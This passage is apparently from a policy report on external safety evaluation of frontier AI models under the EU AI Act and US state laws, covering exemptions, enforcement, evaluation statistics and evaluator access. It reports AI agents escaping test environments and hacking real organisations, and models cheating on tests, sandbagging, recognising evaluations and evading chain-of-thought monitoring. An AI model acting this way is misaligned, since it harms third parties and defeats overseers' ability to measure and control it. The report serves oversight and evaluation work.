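Claude Opus 4.1 is a good candidate. Anthropic released it on 5 August 2025 as a modest upgrade to Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 came out in May, before the Code, so it can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's risk assessment. On SWE-bench Verified, then a popular set of programming problems, the score rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Anthropic could argue that this gain is minor and makes no material difference to the risk of a cyberattack. It would still need suitable benchmarks for biology,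 manipulation and loss of control.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from October 2025, is a harder case. The duty would not apply if Anthropic trained it with less than 10^25 FLOP and the Commission did not designate it. If the duty does apply, Claude Sonnet 4 would be a better reference for biological risk than the larger Opus 4, though both date from May 2025. Anthropic had given Opus 4 extra protection against biological misuse, while it released Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 under a lower safety standard, and a less able model with weaker safeguards is not necessarily safer. Sonnet 4 is a more doubtful reference for cyberattacks, because Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 was better at operating a computer. The same release might therefore be exempt from external testing for one risk and not for another.

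A new flagship model will usually not qualify for the exemption. OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025 as its most capable model, with higher scores than its predecessor o3 in programming and science. To qualify, OpenAI would have had to show that those gains did not materially increase the risk, which is difficult without the kind of testing that the exemption lets a company skip.

A reference model can also lose its status. In July 2026 an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The attack seems to cast doubt on both models on the risks of cyberattacks or loss of control. If OpenAI had relied on either of them to exempt a later model, it would have six months to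 find another reference model or complete the steps it had skipped.

A provider could abuse the exemption by releasing a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and each serving as the reference for the next. The Code does not expressly forbid this, but the AI Office would have good grounds to object, because a reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemption skipped part of it.

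The exemption is valuable because it also removes other duties. The signatory no longer has to give outside evaluators free access after release for that risk. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. This is reasonable for a cheap variant of a well-tested model. But if the company has misjudged the similarity, it no longer has to give access to the outsiders most likely to notice the mistake.

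### The exemption when no evaluator is available

A signatory may also go ahead without an external evaluation if it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It must have started searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify this exemption, too, in its Model Report.

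The Code's figures give an idea of what "early" means. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The public call brings the total to 40 business days, or eight weeks, not counting the time needed to negotiate a contract or read the results. A company that starts looking for evaluators a month before its launch therefore cannot blame a shortage of them.

OpenAI would have struggled to use this exemption for loss of control in GPT-5, because two specialist organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested the model before release. Anthropic would also have had difficulty using it for Opus 4.1, because it had recently worked with outside testers on Opus 4. A smaller signatory such as Mistral might have a better case on manipulation if the few qualified specialists were busy with larger clients. It would need evidence that it had seriously looked for manipulation specialists,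 because a shortage of biologists would not excuse a missing manipulation test.

The weak point is the offer a company makes to evaluators. The Code requires adequate access, time and resources, but does not set a minimum fee or rule out unattractive contract terms. A company could offer too little money, receive no applications and report that it had searched. The AI Office can and should ask to see the offer, because a failed search is convincing only if the offer gave competent evaluators a reason to apply.

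The consequences are milder than those of the similarly-safe exemption in one respect. The duty to give outsiders free access after release remains, so they can still test the model, but only once the public is already using it.

### The requests for information of August 2026

The AI Office first used its new enforcement powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. A law-firm article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

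One set of questions concerned copyright and training data, and the other covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

In its safety questions, the Commission asked what access evaluators received and what the company did about their safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*. The question about recommendations is especially useful because a company can satisfy a duty to commission a test and then ignore the result.

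The AI Office also sent the companies guidance on how to conduct an external evaluation. Virkkunen said models are now so advanced that assessing them takes a high level of expertise and enough time. The guidance helps answer the question Article 55 leaves open. A company that received it and then gave its evaluators three days could not easily claim that it did not know what the regulator expected.

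Accounts differ on whether the requests were binding. The Mondaq article calls them legally binding, as does the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). But Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes this rule for certain AI systems but treats requests to model providers as compulsory, and Stan also reports that a provider can be fined for refusing. The companies replied to the safety questions, according to ECO, so nobody has had to settle whether they were obliged to.

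### Fines and restrictions

The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the Illinois law would limit its first penalty to $1 million.

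The Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, for an incomplete or misleading answer, or for obstructing an evaluation. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a provider that used a slightly outdated benchmark is unlikely to face a fine near the maximum.

For a large developer, losing access to the European market could cost more than a fine. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the provider's answers to its questions are insufficient. The Commission can then demand corrective measures, and in serious cases it can restrict the model's availability or have the provider withdraw or recall it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models. Until those are ready, it will depend heavily on tests that developers run or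 arrange.

### What the Commission has said since

In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had written to the two American companies after deciding that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. The background was the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

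Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The companies were testing the models at the time, which makes the link to a product on the European market less obvious. But Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development.

Some headlines overstated how far the Commission had gone. The summary of *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the AI Office as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, a Commission spokesman had described the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

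On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office was still analysing the August replies, including those on external evaluators. She called requests for information the first step and said the Commission could also open investigations.

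## What makes an evaluation adequate when the law names no test

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws specify how to build a good test. Public bodies have begun to publish voluntary guidance, which is most detailed for simple automated tests and least detailed for the experiments that most closely resemble a real catastrophe. Seemingly minor choices, such as how many attempts a model gets, can determine whether a result looks alarming or reassuring.

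### The parts of a sound evaluation

To use an evaluation score in a release decision, testers must connect it to a claim about the world, such as "this model will not help an amateur make a virus". They need a threat scenario, a task that represents it, a serious effort to bring out the model's ability, a scoring rule, something to compare the score with, and an argument that the result will hold outside the test. Tarn, the imaginary company whose only biological test was a 40-question multiple-choice quiz, did badly on nearly all of these.

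A threat scenario describes who might do the harm, how they would do it and what they would need from the model. A student with a rented laboratory would need different help than a state weapons programme would, and Tarn never decided which of them it had in mind. In the EU's Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to write scenarios for every systemic risk and map the paths from the model to the harm, but let them decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists whether every evaluation needs a scenario among the questions that an international network of government institutes left open in early 2026, partly because some evaluations only compare models on public benchmarks. For a compulsory test of catastrophic risk, a scenario seems indispensable,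 because without one nobody can say which score should worry the company.

The task should resemble the difficult part of the scenario. An amateur can look up facts about viruses but may not know why a cell culture keeps dying, and a quiz mostly tests knowledge of facts. Researchers call the match between a test and the ability it is meant to measure construct validity. Automatic grading can weaken it because testers drift towards abilities that a machine can easily score, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the joint guidance of nine countries and the EU from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

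Even a much better quiz does not show how far a novice would get with the answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about procedures that a chemist could use for good or ill. The data company Scale AI developed it with a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised a possible harmful use. These results are useful evidence about models' knowledge and refusals.

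Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by rewriting prompts, giving it tools, letting it reason for longer or training it further. The Code requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and to give it the tools it will probably have in real use. If a criminal group would let a model work on a hacking task all night, a five-minute limit in the test is too short. Tarn did none of this, so its model's score of 20% mostly measured the refusals.

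Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they try 50 prompts and report the best score, some of the gain is luck on those questions. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets, with two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. It describes tuning and scoring on the same questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. With a 40-question quiz, this split leaves about ten questions for the final score. A model that gets seven of ten right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. That range is too wide to support a release decision, so the network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and cares more about the number of questions in each set.

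Answers that aren't multiple choice are hard to score because two correct ones can differ in every word. The best automatic tool for recognising that they mean the same thing is another language model, which also makes mistakes. The network advises checking an AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The answer key can also be wrong. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers describe grading errors in a customer-service benchmark that made AI agents look overconfident when they were confident and correct. After the researchers removed the faulty items, almost all the agents scored better on predicting their own success.

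A score also needs a comparison. A model's score of 90% is weak evidence of danger if novices with a search engine score 92%. Human uplift studies therefore compare people who have the model with people who have the ordinary alternative, usually the internet.

The last step is to infer from the test results what would happen in the real world, which depends on external validity. Under the Code, a developer may show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions. This documentation helps a reader, but it doesn't establish that the results hold despite those differences. A developer whose test used a toy computer network still has to argue that a hospital's network would be no easier to attack.

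### Rare failures and repeated attempts

Suppose testers ask a model for dangerous instructions 300 times and it refuses every time. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and for small p the solution is p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred clean runs therefore give a 95% upper bound of 1%. A service that receives a million such requests could still answer 10,000 of them. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 clean runs.

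Independence is a strong assumption. If the 300 runs consist of 30 prompts repeated ten times each, and each prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add no information and the bound is 10%. The formula also assumes that real attackers draw their requests from the same pool as the testers. An attacker who searches for weaknesses doesn't, so a test of safeguards needs people who search for them too.

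Repetition has the opposite effect on capability tests. A model that solves a hacking task in 1% of single attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A developer may report the first figure and a critic the second from the same experiment.

Which figure matters depends on the threat. Success within 100 attempts is the better measure for someone attacking a server, who can often see at once whether an attempt worked and can run all 100 overnight at little expense. An amateur biologist may spend weeks on each attempt and be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, so the success rate on the first few attempts is more realistic, unless the model can also check its own advice.

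An average can also hide the difference. One model might have a 1% chance of solving each task in a set, while another always solves one task in 100 and never solves the others. Both average 1%, but after 100 attempts per task the first will have solved about 63% of the tasks and the second still only 1%. Testers have to run each task several times to tell the two apart. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their study of 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They argue that NIST should make repeated runs a basic requirement, since its draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

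Better statistics can get more information from the same test runs. NIST used generalised linear mixed models, which can allow for some questions being harder than others, to analyse the results of 22 language models on three common benchmarks. In many cases this gave a more precise measure of uncertainty than current techniques. But better statistics cannot fix a biased sample or a task that has little to do with the threat.

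### When the model cheats

Models sometimes get high scores without doing the task. The network's examples include searching for the answers online, disabling the checks that a program fails, and finding solution files that the testers left behind. Evaluators then have to decide how to count such a run.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cases of cheating. Its success rate can be correctly calculated as 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those runs, or 70% if cheating counts as success.

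METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much scoring rules can change a result. METR estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours, over 20 times as long, when it counted cheating as success. A third way of scoring cheating gave about 71 hours. METR did not consider these figures robust.

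A copied answer doesn't show whether a model can do the work. The strict rule counts it as a failure, which may understate the danger, and a safety test should not err in that direction. A model that finds a hidden answer file has also shown a skill that a cybersecurity evaluator would want to know about. The best course is to remove the shortcuts and run the test again. If there is no time for that, the evaluator should report all the figures, as METR did.

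A company with a fixed danger threshold has a reason to report the result from only one scoring rule. If Tarn's framework required extra safeguards at 40 hours, its choice of rule would determine whether it needed them. The remedy is to choose the rule before seeing the results, a practice known as preregistration. The network says it is best practice in AI evaluation for evaluators to document and approve their experiments before they start work on the model.

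Someone also has to check whether the model cheated. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random samples would include no cheating 59% of the time (0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should whenever a score is close to a threshold.

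### A trial with novices

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that tests the biological threat much more directly than any quiz. They assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

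Too few participants succeeded for the trial to show whether AI helps amateurs. Only four of 77 finished with AI, and five of 76 without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled a novice's chance of finishing. Results on the individual tasks weakly suggest that AI helps. The AI group did better on four of the five, and in cell culture 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though that difference could also be chance.

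The other problem was that participants used models from mid-2025, which newer ones had already superseded by the time the results came out. A developer therefore cannot cite the trial as evidence that its current model is harmless. The trial does, however, weaken the argument that a high score on biology questions means amateurs can now make viruses.

Trials like this are slow and expensive, and a larger one would be more so. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 700 participants, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They could manage with fewer if they measured easier intermediate goals that more people reach. Official advice on such choices is still at an early stage in the United States, where NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft on 24 November. ("SI"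 is short for super intelligence, a term that also appears in the new name of NIST's AI centre.)

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, which undermines tests of how it tends to behave. It might also hide an ability by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and that undermines tests of what it can do.

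Suppose a model misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real, and it classifies 90% of test runs as tests. Only 30 of 300 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. If the model recognises every test, no number of such runs would provide evidence about its behaviour in real use.

Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the human comparison scored 0.92. These results don't show whether models recognise tests unprompted, or whether they change their behaviour when they do.

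Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. In its July 2026 guidance, the network tells evaluators to report such remarks and discuss how they affect the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and that measuring this unwritten awareness is still an open research problem. A transcript without such remarks is therefore weak evidence that the model was unaware of the test.

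The Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations. Testers can make tasks more realistic, remove obvious clues that the model is being tested, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. But nobody can yet certify that a capable model mistook a test for real use, so a developer should account for this uncertainty in its safety margin.

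### What the published criteria leave open

Three documents now come closest to a general standard for evaluations. They differ in purpose, and only the Code deals directly with catastrophic risks.

| Document | Scope | Most specific advice or requirement | Left to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, July 2025 | All evaluations in a signatory's full assessment of systemic risk | Valid and reproducible results; elicitation that matches likely misusers | Tasks, number of runs, treatment of cheating, acceptable risk |
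| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Automated benchmarks | Clear objectives, documented settings, statistical uncertainty, qualified claims | Number of runs, whether to measure reliability, all other kinds of test |
| International network's guidance, July 2026 | Existing automated tests, mainly of capabilities | Separate questions for tuning and scoring; checks on AI graders | Number of runs, how to count cheating, interpretation of results |

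The Code uses three criteria for scientific rigour. Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test. A developer can support it with large samples, repeated runs under varied conditions and proof that the test questions stayed out of the training data. External validity means that the result also indicates how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. These are good criteria, but they don't establish whether, for example, 50 runs are enough. The Code is more specific about testers' qualifications, suggesting a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, among other options.

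Reproducibility also conflicts with secrecy. If a developer publishes its biology questions, it may help the people it is worried about, and later models may train on the answers. The Code addresses this by letting developers give the data and code securely to the AI Office. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute recommends a similar compromise, in which evaluators are open about their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details.

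NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* offers voluntary guidance for technical staff and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. The network builds on that draft and adds advice on elicitation for outside evaluators. But the network's guidance excludes red teaming, AI agents, tests that need expert judges, tests of a model's tendencies and human uplift studies. Those are the methods an evaluator would most want when testing for risks of cyberattacks, loss of control or biological weapons. The network has said that it will give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

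A developer could therefore follow the network's advice fully and still have no accepted method for evaluating the risks the law covers. It could also run an excellent experiment for which no official guidance exists. An auditor should be able to recognise the quality of such an experiment, and a simple checklist would make that harder.

### Fixed tests or open standards

Tarn's quiz is the best argument for writing tests into law. A company that chooses its own test can choose an easy one, while a compulsory test would make results comparable and leave little doubt about whether the company had complied. NIST already runs a similar voluntary programme. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, it scores models on hidden data with common metrics, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety.

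The usual objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Corporate Compliance Insights points out the same warning in a recent NIST draft. Tests for dangerous capabilities create an unusual incentive because the developer wants a low score. It could train the model to refuse or fail the questions in the legal test while leaving the underlying ability intact. A supporter of fixed tests can answer that an agency should keep the questions secret and replace them often. Scale's head of policy gave FedScoop a similar reason for withholding DualChem's data, which is that models overfit to widely distributed tests.

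Keeping test questions secret helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't make a test cover new threats. A chemistry test will not reveal that a model has learned to break into power stations, and an agency can't write questions about that threat until somebody notices it. Some things are also impractical to test directly, as NIST noted about AI testing generally in an outline for a future standard. In an extreme case from biology, no regulator will ask amateurs to make a real pandemic virus. Any test the law required would have to use a substitute, and experts would keep disagreeing about how good it was.

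Open standards let evaluators fit the test to the model and the threat. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes this approach in a draft method for designing customised assessments, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with one-size-fits-all tests. But customisation also gives a company like Tarn plenty of room to design a test it will pass. Supporters can reply that the company must justify its design to someone who can reject it. That reply is strong in the EU, where the AI Office has this power, but weak in Illinois, where the auditor only has to check whether Tarn ran the test it promised.

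Lawmakers could avoid much of the dilemma by specifying the testing procedure but not the test questions. They could require every developer to choose its scoring rule in advance and to publish the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, how it treated cheating, the comparison group and an upper bound for any failure it did not observe. Such rules would go out of date slowly, because methods such as the 3/n bound don't depend on the model being tested. They would not force a company to identify the right threat, but they would make a weak test much easier to spot. Tarn, for example, would have had to publish alongside its reassuring 20% result that the model had one attempt at each question and refused to answer most of them.

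## What evaluators are allowed to see

Tarn's virology quiz gave a reassuring score because the model refused most of the questions. An outside evaluator would notice this quickly, but could fix it only if Tarn supplied a version of the model that answers them. Even skilled evaluators can run only the tests their access allows. Deeper access allows better tests, but it also increases the potential damage if an evaluator is careless, dishonest or hacked.

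### From a public account to the training records

An evaluator with the least access uses the released model as any customer would. The evaluator can see how the product treats ordinary users and look for ways around its safeguards, and this access adds almost no risk of theft. But the safeguards can make a score misleadingly low, as they did for Tarn, and usage limits may prevent the hundreds of repeated runs needed for a precise estimate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such tests come too late to inform the release decision.

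A developer can solve these problems by giving evaluators an unsafeguarded version before release. This version has no refusal training, and the classifiers that scan requests and answers for dangerous content are turned off. Evaluators can then measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. If they test both versions, they also learn how much the company relies on those safeguards. For example, if the unsafeguarded version solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the public one solves 2%, the company relies on its safeguards to block almost all of that capability. This access also creates a new risk, because anyone with the evaluator's password could use the model to plan a real attack.

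Even honest evaluators can lose control of such a model. In July 2026 agents that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents access to the open internet, to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. It discovered the problem on 28 July, when its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison wrote that attacks on real targets were entirely unsurprising under those conditions. Restricting the agents' internet access would have made the test less realistic but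 spared strangers the risk. In October AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the remaining work.

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers often hide the full text from customers. An evaluator who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model tried and failed or deliberately underperformed. The main risk to the developer is that a competitor with enough of these texts could train its own model to imitate them. Chains of thought are also becoming less reliable as evidence. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning, although the finding came largely from tests that instructed them to do so.

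A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Evaluators who can see these probabilities can detect rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of choosing the word that begins a dangerous answer. An evaluator who sees only the answers has a 37% chance of missing it in 1,000 attempts (0.999^1000), while one who sees the probabilities can read off the 0.1% after a single request. For a whole answer of n tokens, the calculation is

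P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of a token given the ones before it. The result covers only one wording, so the model's true chance of giving a dangerous answer is at least that high. These figures can also reveal trade secrets. A model calculates its scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. An outsider with enough scores can work out how long that list is, which is a clue to the model's size and design.

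Some evaluators can also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples they choose. If a few dozen examples turn a poor chemistry score into a good one, the model probably already had the knowledge and was withholding it or misunderstanding the task. This makes fine-tuning a useful check for sandbagging. After thousands of examples, the result is harder to interpret because the evaluator may have taught the model the skill. Fine-tuning can also make the model more dangerous than the one the developer supplied, and a leaked set of training examples could help criminals do the same to a model they can download.

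The deepest technical access includes a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and its parameters, or weights. Researchers can train a simple detector, called a probe, on activations from known lies and known honest answers, then use it to check new answers. A probe might also pick up signs that a model has recognised a test even if its output doesn't mention it. With gradients, which show how a small internal change would affect the output, evaluators can search for attacks methodically instead of by trial and error. On models with public weights, such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning missed. But Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full access of this kind on a closed model.

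Weights are also the most valuable thing to steal. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable disk. A thief with a copy can train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

Evaluators can learn things from training records and staff that they cannot learn by testing the model. The records may show how much of the training data concerned virology, whether the data included the test questions, and whether internal tests gave worse results than the published ones. An employee may remember a test that the company abandoned halfway. But this access can also reveal the company's methods, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators are a step towards access to records and staff.

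### The proposed Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues sort these forms of access into three Access Levels (AL). The levels are based only on what an evaluator can see and how much time the evaluator has, unlike the assurance levels that others have proposed for audits.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | "Black-box": queries, unsafeguarded versions, snapshots from training, visible reasoning, filters on or off | Adds "grey-box" access: fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Adds "white-box" access: all activations and gradients, custom training objectives, the filters themselves |
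| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, safeguards and how well they perform, the company's assertions about its own tests | Adds tool settings and a detailed description of how the company ran its tests | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
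| Suggested use | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |
| Matching standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" methods |

The last row is the most debatable, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, because the Code of Practice does not define levels of access. They treat AL1 as the minimum for a signatory, but the Code's general principles suggest a higher standard, since they often call for at least the state of the art. On that reading, AL2 would be normal for a new flagship model, and AL1 would be suitable only where the risk is plainly low. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

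Evaluators have often had less time than even AL1 calls for. Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after the Code's publication. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than the 20 business days the Code suggests, but their review relied on public documents, so some private arrangements may have allowed more time.

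In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Tests are also getting longer. In an AISI hacking exercise described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into a simulated company network. An evaluator with one week could complete only three such runs one after another, so would need permission to run many at once. AISI still regarded its results as showing the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may change the model before the evaluators finish.

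Evaluators also receive little information. In one case, OpenAI only attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. No company appears to have told evaluators more about its training data than the broad categories in AL1. But extra documents would be of limited use to an evaluator with a week to read them. Access to token probabilities would help more, because it reduces the number of runs evaluators need.

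### Who has a right to what

The European Commission has a clearer legal power to demand access to the model itself than any other European or American body that checks frontier models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can test a model when a provider's answers are insufficient or when investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

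The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do the testing. It can request access through an application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests to a model, or through further technical means, including source code. The request must state its reasons and a deadline.

A language model's abilities are mostly in its weights, so its source code may reveal little about what it can do. Article 92 does not mention weights, activations or versions without safeguards. Its phrase about further technical means probably covers access to them where that is appropriate, but a provider could argue in court that it is not. The procedure also suits a model already on the market better than one about to be released.

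Evaluators whom a developer hires under the Code have a weaker position, because their access depends on the developer's voluntary commitment. Samwald and colleagues say evaluators should get, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, visible reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, past test results, enough computing time and help from engineers. An evaluator who receives less has no obvious way to enforce the commitment. But the developer must describe in its Model Report the access it gave, or have the evaluator describe it to the AI Office directly, so the regulator can at least see which evaluators got only a week and a chat interface.

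The Code also protects evaluators' test material from the developer. A signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external pre-release test without the evaluator's permission. For post-release tests, it may use the results only to assess and reduce risk, and needs express permission to train on the test material. Without such rules, a developer could train its next model on an evaluator's secret questions so that it passes the test.

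Illinois auditors can read a company's unredacted records but have no express right to use the model. Tarn's auditor could therefore find logs showing that the model refused most of the quiz, but be unable to check what it would have answered without its refusal training. The auditor could argue that the model is among the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Tarn could reply, with good reason, that the records alone are enough to check whether it followed its framework.

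### Protection for researchers

Researchers can also test released models without an agreement, but the developer might close their accounts or sue them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers called for "safe harbours", legal and technical protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out that existing legal protections cover security testing of software but do not clearly extend to testing for bias or harmful answers.

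The Code goes some way towards a safe harbour. Signatories' promise not to retaliate covers both legal and technical measures, provided that the evaluators:

- do not intentionally disrupt the service
- do not intentionally misuse users' confidential data in breach of EU law
- do not intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
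- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

These are reasonable conditions, and the word "intentionally" protects an evaluator who makes an honest mistake. But the promise binds only the company that signed it. If an evaluator's agent broke into a hospital's network by accident, the hospital could still sue and a prosecutor could still investigate. It is also unclear whether the promise covers a researcher with an ordinary paid account, because it appears in a passage about evaluators to whom the company has given access.

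### Access by agreement in Britain and the United States

AISI and its American counterpart, the NIST centre then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), get their access through voluntary agreements. AISI has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off developers' filters. It has also tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and attacked the systems companies use to monitor their own models internally.

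CAISI's access is harder to judge, because the most detailed account comes from a developer with an interest in presenting it well. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and tested it again after release. The early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built. The team found two security flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. The team might have stopped at its first conclusion if it had had only a few days and no prior knowledge of the system.

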